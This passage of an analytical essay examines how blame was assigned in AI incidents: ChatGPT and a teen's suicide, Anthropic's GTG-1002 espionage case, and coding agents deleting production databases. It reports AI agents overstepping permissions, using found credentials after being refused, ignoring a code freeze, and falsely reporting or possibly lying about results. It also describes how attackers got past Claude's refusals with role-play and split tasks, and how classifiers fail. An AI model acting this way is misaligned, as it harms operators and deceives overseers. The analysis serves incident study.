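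The argument needs only three claims: that OpenAI did not want this behaviour, that the behaviour came from training, and that developers will use the same training methods for more capable models. It does not depend on the chatbot having wished Adam any harm. The Model Spec's rule against helping with self-harm supports the first claim. The drop in test scores over longer conversations suggests that training had failed to make the model follow the rule reliably. It is less clear how far the lesson extends to more capable models. Companies can add tests for problems they know about, as OpenAI has done for sycophancy and long conversations. Soares worries about failures that nobody has thought to test for, where the first sign may be a much larger disaster.

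An obvious objection to calling this an alignment failure is that OpenAI rewarded approval, measured how often people came back, and got a chatbot that people liked and came back to. On this view, the chatbot's behavior resulted from a business decision, and the term "alignment failure" obscures that. There is evidence for this. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in trials of the April update had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, and that OpenAI released the update although the staff who check the model's tone had found it too sycophantic. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers.

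OpenAI says that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent, and it withdrew the April update within days even though many users had liked it. This suggests that the company did not want the extreme form of the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the company did not want the milder form, which it kept on sale for much longer.

The disagreement is partly about the word "asked". If a firm pays its salespeople only by volume, they may lie to customers. The pay scheme explains the lying, and the managers deserve blame for it, even though they may not have wanted anyone to lie. Alignment researchers have worried for decades about this gap between what a developer rewards and what the developer wants. So the objection is right about responsibility, but it leaves open whether the behaviour was an alignment failure in the looser sense.

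Evidence about what people at OpenAI knew and accepted would settle that. If staff understood that the model was validating suicidal users, and kept it that way because those users stayed longer, then the model was doing what its developer accepted. By the standard of its developer's intent, the model would not be misaligned, and the company's conduct would be far more culpable than an alignment failure. If staff instead expected the model to follow the Model Spec in long conversations and never checked, that would be an alignment failure and quite possibly negligence too. The public evidence fits this second account better. It shows that OpenAI wanted people to enjoy the product, wrote a rule against helping with self-harm, and did too little to find out what happened when that aim and that rule conflicted.

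The stricter definition is much harder to apply because it requires the model to know that it is violating someone's intent. In one late message, the chatbot told Adam, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." The Raines treat this as evidence that it recognized what he meant to do. It could equally be a stock sympathetic phrase from a model trained to sound understanding. GPT-4o writes no chain of thought before it answers, so there is no private reasoning to compare with the message.

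Resampling would be more informative. Investigators could remove the stored memories, cut the earlier months of conversation, or state plainly that the user is 16 and in danger. If stating the danger stopped the harmful answers, it would be more likely that the model had failed to recognise the situation. If the answers changed only when the long history was removed, that would point to the weakening of safety training that OpenAI described. Investigators would need the exact version of GPT-4o that Adam used on each date, his memory settings and his full history. OpenAI is most likely to have all of these.

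### What disclosure could reveal

A lawsuit is one of the few ways for outsiders to get such records. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the Superior Court of California that they expected discovery of "terabytes" of data and many depositions. A design-defect claim gives them grounds to request much that would interest an alignment researcher. To weigh risks against benefits, they need to know which reward signals OpenAI used and how heavily it weighted each, what its trials showed about engagement, which testers objected, and why the software that flagged 377 messages never ended a conversation. Evidence that a safer design was feasible could include versions of the model that OpenAI trained but did not release. The records could also show whether the company had accepted the behaviour or missed it.

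The public will see only some of this. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets and users' conversations confidential, and the Raine transcripts that OpenAI filed are already under seal. Lawyers also ask for what helps their case. Internal emails about a rushed launch are easier to present to a jury than an experiment on an old version of a model, and the families can win without the experiment. To prove a design defect, they don't have to show that GPT-4o understood that Adam was in danger, that it acted against OpenAI's wishes, or which stage of training was responsible. Even a jury that accepted everything in the complaint would not be asked why the model kept talking. If OpenAI settles before a verdict, as Character Technologies did, the records that might answer that question will probably stay with the company.

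## The 2025 Claude espionage campaign, attributed to a Chinese state group

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic held the records, as the companies in the chatbot lawsuits do, but it was making an accusation rather than defending itself. Outsiders had to decide how much of the accusation to take on trust.

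Anthropic's full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's internal label for people who abuse AI. The group used Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and run software by itself, against about 30 targets, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, put the number at four. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts, notifying victims and working with the authorities.

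Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) describes asking Claude Code for a hacking program and getting a blunt refusal. The attackers got past the training with role-play. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

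### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from finding weaknesses to exploiting them and choosing which data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. A day later, it corrected that announcement's figure for Claude's peak activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

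The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was about 3 to 5%. But people also built the software that fed Claude its tasks. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Counting that labour would raise the human share, possibly by a lot.

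Academics disagreed about whether to call the campaign autonomous. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that it looked more like advanced automation under human direction, and she found the 90% figure hard to accept. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely organised them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable Claude's work had been. Without that information, only Anthropic can check the estimate of 80 to 90%.

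### How investigators attribute a cyberattack to a state

Tracing an attack usually leads to a computer, which the attackers may have rented or hijacked. Investigators must then work out who was using it and who, if anyone, was directing them. Much of the evidence is circumstantial. Investigators compare the servers, tools and habits with those of earlier operations, consider which government would want the stolen information, and look at what hours the attackers worked. They then state how confident they are in their conclusion, which is a judgement that falls short of proof.

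Anthropic stated "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its November report gave no evidence for this. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Star, noted the omission. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said there was more evidence that he could not reveal. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a similar account, printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He added that the operators kept to a Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

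The evidence varies widely in strength. The working hours fit anyone in the same time zone and are easy to fake. The holidays suggest people who live or work in China, but so do many criminals and contractors. The overlap with known state groups is potentially much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it without the underlying data. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence". Beijing routinely rejects such accusations, so his objection is weak evidence of who was responsible, but it was a fair description of what Anthropic had published by then.

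Security researchers also criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that reports on intrusions usually include. Murray explains that other organisations use these to check whether the same attackers have hit them. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained no actionable intelligence, and a security specialist quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said little in it could be verified. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps those organisations protect themselves, but it leaves everyone else unable to test the attribution.

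Other doubts concerned motive. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and speculated that they had wanted to be seen. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have something to gain from the attribution. Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced AI chips out of China, an argument that depends on the hackers being Chinese and is stronger if they worked for the state. None of this makes the attribution false, and Anthropic would have been unlikely to share its evidence with the authorities if it had invented the story, but public confidence in the attribution still depends mostly on trust in Anthropic.

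Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI supplies skills that once required a well-funded team. One group in the report, GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations and looked for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic describes its members as Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates, and calls the operation espionage without naming a state sponsor. For a Russian group, GTG-20006, Anthropic could point to public reporting by others that linked the same actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. The 2025 attribution had no such public support from outside the company.

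### Chinese espionage, AI misuse or AI autonomy

Politicians and journalists mostly repeated Anthropic's attribution but emphasised different parts of it. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced a hearing on an "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" operation by the People's Republic of China. Its members wrote that Chinese hackers had "manipulated" Claude-based tools, and presented the case as a warning that foreign adversaries could use American AI. The announcement also described the attack as "against the U.S. company", as if Anthropic had been the victim. Graham told the hearing that nobody had compromised Claude's code or got into Anthropic's labs. In its letter to the company, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) recognised Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the activity.

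Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director that the hackers had directed Claude to attack "autonomously". In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, which covers government technology, they said Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation "without any human involvement". Anthropic's own account described less autonomy, with people approving the move to each major stage.

Press headlines differed in a similar way. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* presented people as the actors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) combined the country and the technology in the phrase "Chinese AI cyberattack". *Fortune*'s headline for Smith (2025), *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'*, repeated the company's phrase about an attack without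 substantial human intervention.

"Autonomy" in these accounts refers to how much of the work the model did without help. It does not indicate whether the model followed the attackers' instructions or understood them. A reader of the coverage could have learned that Claude was alarmingly capable and that China was to blame without wondering why a model trained to refuse such work had agreed to do it.

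### What misuse leaves unexplained

This campaign was misuse in Shah and colleagues' sense. Graham said the group "maliciously misused" the model, and nothing in the published account suggests that Claude would have attacked these organisations without being asked.

Attributing the campaign to a Chinese state group identifies who had the bad intent, but it doesn't explain why Claude's safety training failed. The simplest explanation is that Claude believed the cover story that it was doing authorised security testing. Authorised testers and criminals do many of the same things, and the difference is the owner's permission, which a model usually cannot check. Anthropic says that each task appeared legitimate in isolation and that Claude lacked the broader malicious context. If so, Claude helped the attackers by mistake.

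This explanation fits less well with other parts of Anthropic's account, which describe Claude tracking operations over several days, sorting stolen data by its intelligence value, and documenting the whole attack so that another team could take over. A company testing a client's defences has little reason to sort the client's data that way. Perhaps no single copy of Claude saw enough to become suspicious, since the attackers spread the work over many accounts, or perhaps some copies did see enough and carried on anyway.

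Resampling Claude's responses from late in the campaign, with a plain statement added that the targets had not agreed to any test, could help separate these possibilities. If Claude then nearly always refused, the attackers had probably fooled it. If it usually continued, the cover story would explain much less, and Anthropic would have to consider whether Claude had recognised the harm and gone ahead. Such harmful compliance could count as misalignment even on the strict definition. Anthropic's report includes no such experiment and no chain of thought from the attacks.

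On the public evidence, this failure is best described as a lack of robustness. A model's safety behaviour is robust if it holds up when somebody works hard to defeat it, and Claude's held up against Murray's direct request but not against a prepared deception. Whether this was also an alignment failure in the looser sense is less clear. Anthropic wants Claude to help real security testers, so it has to let the model accept some claims that the model can't verify. It did not want Claude to accept such a claim from people attacking banks and governments in several countries. Anthropic partly intended the tendency, but it went too far.

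Whether the attackers fooled Claude affects what Anthropic should fix. If they did, Claude needs more practice with deceptive requests or better information about who is asking. If it saw through their story and continued anyway, more practice at spotting lies would do little good. The measures Anthropic listed after the campaign were mainly account bans, better classifiers (software that flags suspicious use) and work on early detection. These don't depend on Claude's judgement, so they are sensible in either case, but their success would not show what went wrong with that judgement.

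Misuse explains Claude's false reports to its operators even less well. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers plainly did not want this, since they had to check everything. Anthropic called the behaviour hallucination and an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Murray wrote that Claude "frequently lied" and, in the next sentence, called this a classic case of hallucination.

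Hallucinating and lying are different. A model hallucinates when it produces something false without good grounds for it, which is normally a mistake. It lies when it represents the truth but reports something else. Suppose Claude tried a stolen password and saw the login fail. If it then reported success because it had lost track of the result, that would be a lack of ability. If its reasoning noted the failure and it reported success anyway, that would be deception of the kind METR scores in its catalogue, even though the user was a spy. Training could also produce something in between if it rewarded claims of success that nobody checked. Nobody has offered evidence that Claude had become suspicious and was sabotaging the attackers, and coding agents also overstate their results to honest users.

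Anthropic could probably resolve many of these cases by comparing Claude's reports with the tool outputs it had just read, if it still has the logs. The answer would matter outside espionage too, because a model that misreports failed logins to a hacker may also misreport failed tests to an engineer.

### The same method in other hands

By September 2026, according to Anthropic, GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals, partly because anyone could now download software that did much of what the 2025 group had built for itself. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

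In most of the cyber operations, Claude carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed what it stole. The amount of supervision varied widely:

- GTG-20006, the Russian group, had a person make each targeting decision. Yet AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products began to detect it, and some scheduled jobs copied victims' files with no human involved.
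- An affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attempt to reach the model failed.
- GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist, tracked 42 targets linked to European politics and got inside at least 14 of them.

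Anthropic says, however, that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it. It also treats autonomy and harm as separate, because a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Its wider report, *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), supports this with the case of a consultant in Mali who relied on Claude as the main engineer for a surveillance system covering 25 million phones. The project required ordinary engineering help and a client with bad intentions, but not an AI agent acting on its own.

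The report also contains better evidence than the 2025 case that Claude sometimes noticed a problem. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. Claude flagged the political weighting, and the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The refusal shows that the training could work against a determined user, but a change of wording was sometimes enough to get round an objection. If the relabelling happened within one conversation, Claude had already seen what the scores were for, so deception is a weaker excuse.

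Anthropic called all of this "misuse", and the press again focused on the human adversaries. Basu's article says Claude "was exploited for war, spying and repression". That emphasis is right for most of these cases, because the buyers, spies and extortionists knew what they wanted.

### When "misuse" stops being adequate

Misuse can be an adequate description at any level of automation, because the word refers to a person's purpose rather than how much of the work they did. Somebody who sets a timer to start a fire is an arsonist even if they are asleep when it starts. GTG-20006's scheduled jobs ran with nobody watching, but they were still misuse because they did what the people who set them up wanted.

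Misuse is an inadequate description when the harm depends on a choice that the attacker neither made nor wanted. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal a retailer's customer records, and the agent also shuts down a hospital on the same network to make itself harder to detect. Misuse explains why the agent was on the network but not why it shut down the hospital, and an investigator who looked no further than the criminal would miss the more dangerous behaviour. The test is whether the attacker would recognise the action as something they had asked for.

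By that test, GTG-1002 was misuse throughout, apart from the false reports. According to Graham's written testimony, the models still asked for approval before moving on to exploitation or using stolen credentials. The campaign wasn't a loss of control either, since the operators were the attackers and could have stopped it. Some of the 2026 operations are less clear-cut. In what Anthropic calls "vibe hacking", operators give an agent a general goal and often don't understand the systems it enters. GTG-10007 ran a reconnaissance workflow in which each round of findings expanded the list of targets for the next. A person had designed the workflow, but it could add organisations that nobody had named.

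Misuse does not apply when no person has a harmful purpose, as in the intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which no person directed. In cases between that one and GTG-1002, investigators need the attacker's instructions as well as the agent's actions to tell what the person chose. Anthropic could examine both because the attackers used its service, an advantage that Graham stressed to Congress. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators may have only the damage and whatever traces the agent left, and the attackers will have a strong incentive to blame the AI.

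## Deleted databases and outages, attributed to permissions and user error

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending, stopped working in part of mainland China. No attacker was involved. An Amazon engineer had been working with Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. Because Amazon sells Kiro, it has reason to blame a person rather than the AI.

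### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption

The Financial Times made the story public in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the computing resources and settings that the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that AWS treated such agents as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers had not asked a second person to approve the changes, which they would normally have done. One senior employee called two outages of this kind "small but entirely foreseeable".

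Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

In both accounts, an engineer with too much access was using Kiro and a service went down. Amazon disputes the AI's role in causing the outage and how significant the outage was, calling it brief without giving a duration. It also disputes the report of a second outage, involving an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. It first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely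 false". These statements are compatible if the second incident happened somewhere that Amazon does not count as AWS.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it. Amazon later began requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems customers depend on, and gave staff more training.

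Three months after the interruption, Amazon's retail business held a meeting about its own outages. The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that someone soon deleted the reference to AI. This is weak evidence about Kiro, because the retail site is a separate business and AI-assisted changes are not necessarily an agent's own decisions. But the rule requiring senior approval specifically for AI-assisted changes suggests that the company thought AI made a difference.

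### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's main argument is that the same fault could have occurred "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct as a statement about access, because a destructive command from an account with enough permissions does the same damage whoever issues it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) provide evidence for this in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They first ran their experiment without AI, writing a library of 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, and having a script run them on four widely used databases. With no backup prepared, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected records.

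An ordinary developer tool with the engineer's role, such as a deployment script, would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that command into it. According to the Financial Times, the engineers gave Kiro a problem and Kiro chose to delete the environment. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to do this, but not why it chose deletion over a repair.

Calling the AI's involvement a coincidence implies that engineers with the same access, working on the same problems, would delete live environments about as often as Kiro does. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. In the second part of their study, Kaya and colleagues gave four AI models the same tasks on nine kinds of database. With the databases' standard settings, the share of runs that permanently destroyed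 protected records ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with losses, the model destroyed only a backup copy, which the instructions for one task came close to requesting. For original records alone, the range was 1.5% to 8.1%. These were small models running on a laptop, so the results can't be used to estimate how often Kiro errs, but they show that tools with identical access can differ several-fold in how often they destroy records.

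Cloud engineers often rebuild an environment from its written definition instead of repairing it, which is good practice for a disposable test environment. Kiro may have innocently mistaken a live environment for a disposable one. It may also have known that the service was live, and either not considered what customers would lose during the rebuild or considered it and gone ahead. Nobody has reported an instruction to leave the environment in place. If there was none, Kiro at most disregarded what any engineer would obviously want.

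Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. The August 2026 version of AWS's *Privacy and security*, part of the product's documentation, describes exceptions. Commands need approval unless the user has added them to a trusted list, where a single asterisk covers every command. In the default mode, changes to files take effect immediately. If similar rules applied in December, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had earlier told Kiro not to ask. If somebody approved it, a person made the decision, and "user error" is a reasonably good description. If Kiro had been told not to ask, nobody may have seen the command until it had run. Amazon's public statements don't make clear which happened. The misconfigured role doesn't settle it either, because a role determines what AWS will permit, while an approval prompt determines whether a person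 sees the command beforehand.

Amazon presumably has most of what it would need to find out why Kiro chose deletion:

- the engineer's request, any standing instructions, and the record of approvals
- the files and labels that Kiro read, which would show whether anything marked the environment as live
- any reasoning it wrote, particularly about a repair that it considered and rejected
- enough of the original set-up to resample from just before the deletion

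If Kiro stopped deleting the environment once told that customers were using it, the original choice was probably a mistake. If it usually carried on, the investigators could add an instruction to ask first. An agent that understood the instruction and knew customers were using the environment, but still deleted it, would meet the strict definition of misalignment. If Kiro chose an easy repair whenever the investigators offered one, that would suggest it had been avoiding effort, as Kimi K2 Thinking did when it bypassed the coding check.

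*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers how a reliable log might have helped in nine reported incidents. In one, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she believed it lost this instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space. If the system had recorded her consent in a structured form, an investigator could have used the log to identify each unapproved deletion. But the log would not have shown whether the agent had lost the instruction or ignored it. To find that out, the investigator would also have to see the summary the agent was working from.

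### The company, the developer and the suppliers

Other deletions led to quite different attributions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He also complained that it had covered up faults with invented data and reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame him. In a post reprinted by NDTV, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and a postmortem. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began automatically separating development and live databases, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

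Masad accepted responsibility on behalf of his company, but the remedies he announced were mostly about access. Replit began separating the databases over the weekend, before the postmortem "to determine exactly what happened." The company could fix the access that allowed the deletion without knowing why its agent had ignored the freeze.

The evidence that an agent disregarded an instruction is much stronger in Lemkin's case than in the AWS case, because Lemkin had stated the freeze explicitly. The agent's confession adds little. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and that the agent agreed and listed what it had done. His question already contained the accusation, and a model inclined to agree with its user would probably confess regardless of whether it had forgotten the freeze, misunderstood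 what it covered or knowingly broken it. The agent's reasoning from just before the deletion would be far better evidence.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he then recovered the data. He thought the agent had either made this up or not known about the option. If the agent did not know, this was another mistake, but if it knew, it was deceiving a user about damage it had caused, which is more worrying than the deletion. Replit's separation of databases does not address such deception.

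Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data engineering community DataTalks.Club, blamed himself for the deletion of its production database. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from his existing course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes what happened next in unusual detail.

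Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. While Claude was doing this, he gave it an archive from his old computer for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said that it could not continue as before and would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because this "would be cleaner and simpler". Grigorev saw the message, thought it was logical and did not intervene. The command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

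"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had relied too much on the agent, had not tested his backups and had made the database too easy to delete. It is fair for him to take the blame, because he had read what the agent was about to do and could have stopped it. The safety driver in Elish's account of the Uber crash, by contrast, was monitoring software whose decisions she could not see.

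His account also explains why the agent chose wholesale deletion, which Amazon's does not. Claude chose it because it was simpler, and seems to have assumed that the state file listed only the duplicates. This was false because Claude had replaced the file, and its own transcript contained everything it needed to notice that. The deletion was most likely a mistake, but a careless one, because Claude had switched from a method that targeted specific resources to one that would remove everything on a list.

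Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of the rental software company PocketOS in nine seconds. In April 2026 the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data, and wrote of "systemic failures", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when its credentials failed to match. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with far wider powers than the task needed, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database and backups. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

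The overly broad token and the storage of backups on the same volume were both misconfigurations. But nobody had given the agent that token for this task, and it could have stopped and asked when its own credentials did not work. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the deletion both as mistaken and as the agent's "autonomous decision". Both could be true, since the agent may have decided to use the token and been wrong about what it would delete.

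Anthropic calls this sort of conduct "overeager". *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists it as one of four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent may also make an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, or somebody may have hijacked it with planted instructions. Finally, it may be misaligned, which Anthropic defines here as pursuing a goal of its own and says it does not currently see in practice.

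That definition is narrower than Shah and colleagues', under which an agent can be misaligned while sincerely trying to finish its user's task. If the PocketOS agent had realised that nobody would approve of its using the token, and had used it anyway, it would be overeager under Anthropic's definition and misaligned under Shah and colleagues'. "Overeager" may well describe the motive accurately, but it also excludes such cases from the count of misalignment by definition, however clearly the agent understood that it was overstepping.

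### The case for fixing permissions first

Engineers have good reasons to concentrate on permissions anyway. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access to production without peer review. A limit on access works against a confused, overeager or hostile agent, so the operator doesn't need to know which it has. Anthropic makes the same point about its four causes, since the defence against each is to block the action.

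The operator can also act quickly. While AWS was still looking for his data, Grigorev switched on deletion protection and set up separate backups. He couldn't have retrained Claude, even if he had known why it acted that way. A database owner would be making a serious mistake by spending weeks studying the agent's motives while leaving the credentials unchanged.

The experiments support this advice. When Kaya and colleagues repeated their scripted mistakes with the minimum backups that the database makers recommend, permanent losses fell from 68 to zero. Restricting an agent's permissions also helped where the restriction covered the damaging command. On Valkey, a database in which a single command can erase everything, the agents destroyed original records in 48 of 432 runs with standard settings and in none with restricted ones.

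The design of the software around the model also matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agents did something the user had not authorised. The same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, a program that asks before continuing, and in 27.7% inside a more permissive program.

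Asking a person for permission is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention after enough of them. Its alternative is a classifier that checks actions and blocks the dangerous ones. In a test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the classifier let through 17%. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the classifier was the default in Claude Code by August 2026. An engineer at the software company Gusto, who still checks every step by hand when working on production systems, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair to him because he has kept enough control, but it would be less fair to an engineer who had left the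 checking to the classifier, as the default setting encourages.

### What the fix leaves in place

One reply is that limiting permissions doesn't change the tendency that made the limits necessary, and the same experiments provide some evidence for this. On PostgreSQL, another common database, original records were lost in 21 of 432 runs with or without restricted permissions. The restrictions blocked commands that remove a whole table but let the agent delete rows, which many applications have to allow. In a task about freeing disk space, agents that had been refused a command went on to delete rows from the same table in 6 of 36 runs.

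Some agents also tried to get around their restrictions. Kaya and colleagues had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted permissions saw the password in 106 runs and used it in 24 of them, nearly always after the database had denied a request. This closely resembles the PocketOS deletion. Most of these agents were trying to make a change that was part of their task, so a sinister motive isn't needed to explain what they did. But a restriction is less reliable when the agent treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing the task.

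When Qu and colleagues told Claude Code exactly what it was allowed to touch, it overstepped in none of the test scenarios, compared with 17.1% when they removed only that statement. This suggests that agents often fail to work out limits that a sensible colleague would take for granted, which is closer to a mistake than to defiance. That explanation fits the Replit case poorly, because Lemkin had stated the limit. Rates of overstepping also differed by up to 15.9 percentage points between models within the same program, so the tendency depends partly on how developers trained them.

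Ordinary tests of coding ability may miss unrequested changes that agents make to their computing environment. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made such changes in up to 53% of runs on one set of tasks, while still appearing to complete the work. If a developer rewards completed tasks without checking for these side effects, training does little to discourage them. That would be an alignment failure in the looser sense, and checking access settings would not reveal it.

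The people who fix permissions cannot change the model. Grigorev now runs every destructive command himself, which protects only DataTalks.Club. In July 2026 another developer's agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. In October an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Each newly affected operator can respond with better backups and narrower access, and can correctly call the old settings a cause.

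An operator can narrow an agent's credentials the same day and also send the transcript to the model's developer. A correct finding of misconfiguration can end the inquiry too early, since a second look may change the answer. Anthropic first attributed its own test incidents to misconfiguration and later to misalignment. Amazon both made and operated the agent in the AWS case, so it was unusually well placed to investigate both the permissions and the agent's behavior. Its peer review protects its own production systems, but a customer who gives Kiro a broad role still doesn't know whether it tends to delete what it could repair.

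## Grok's offensive outputs, attributed to an employee, to code and to users

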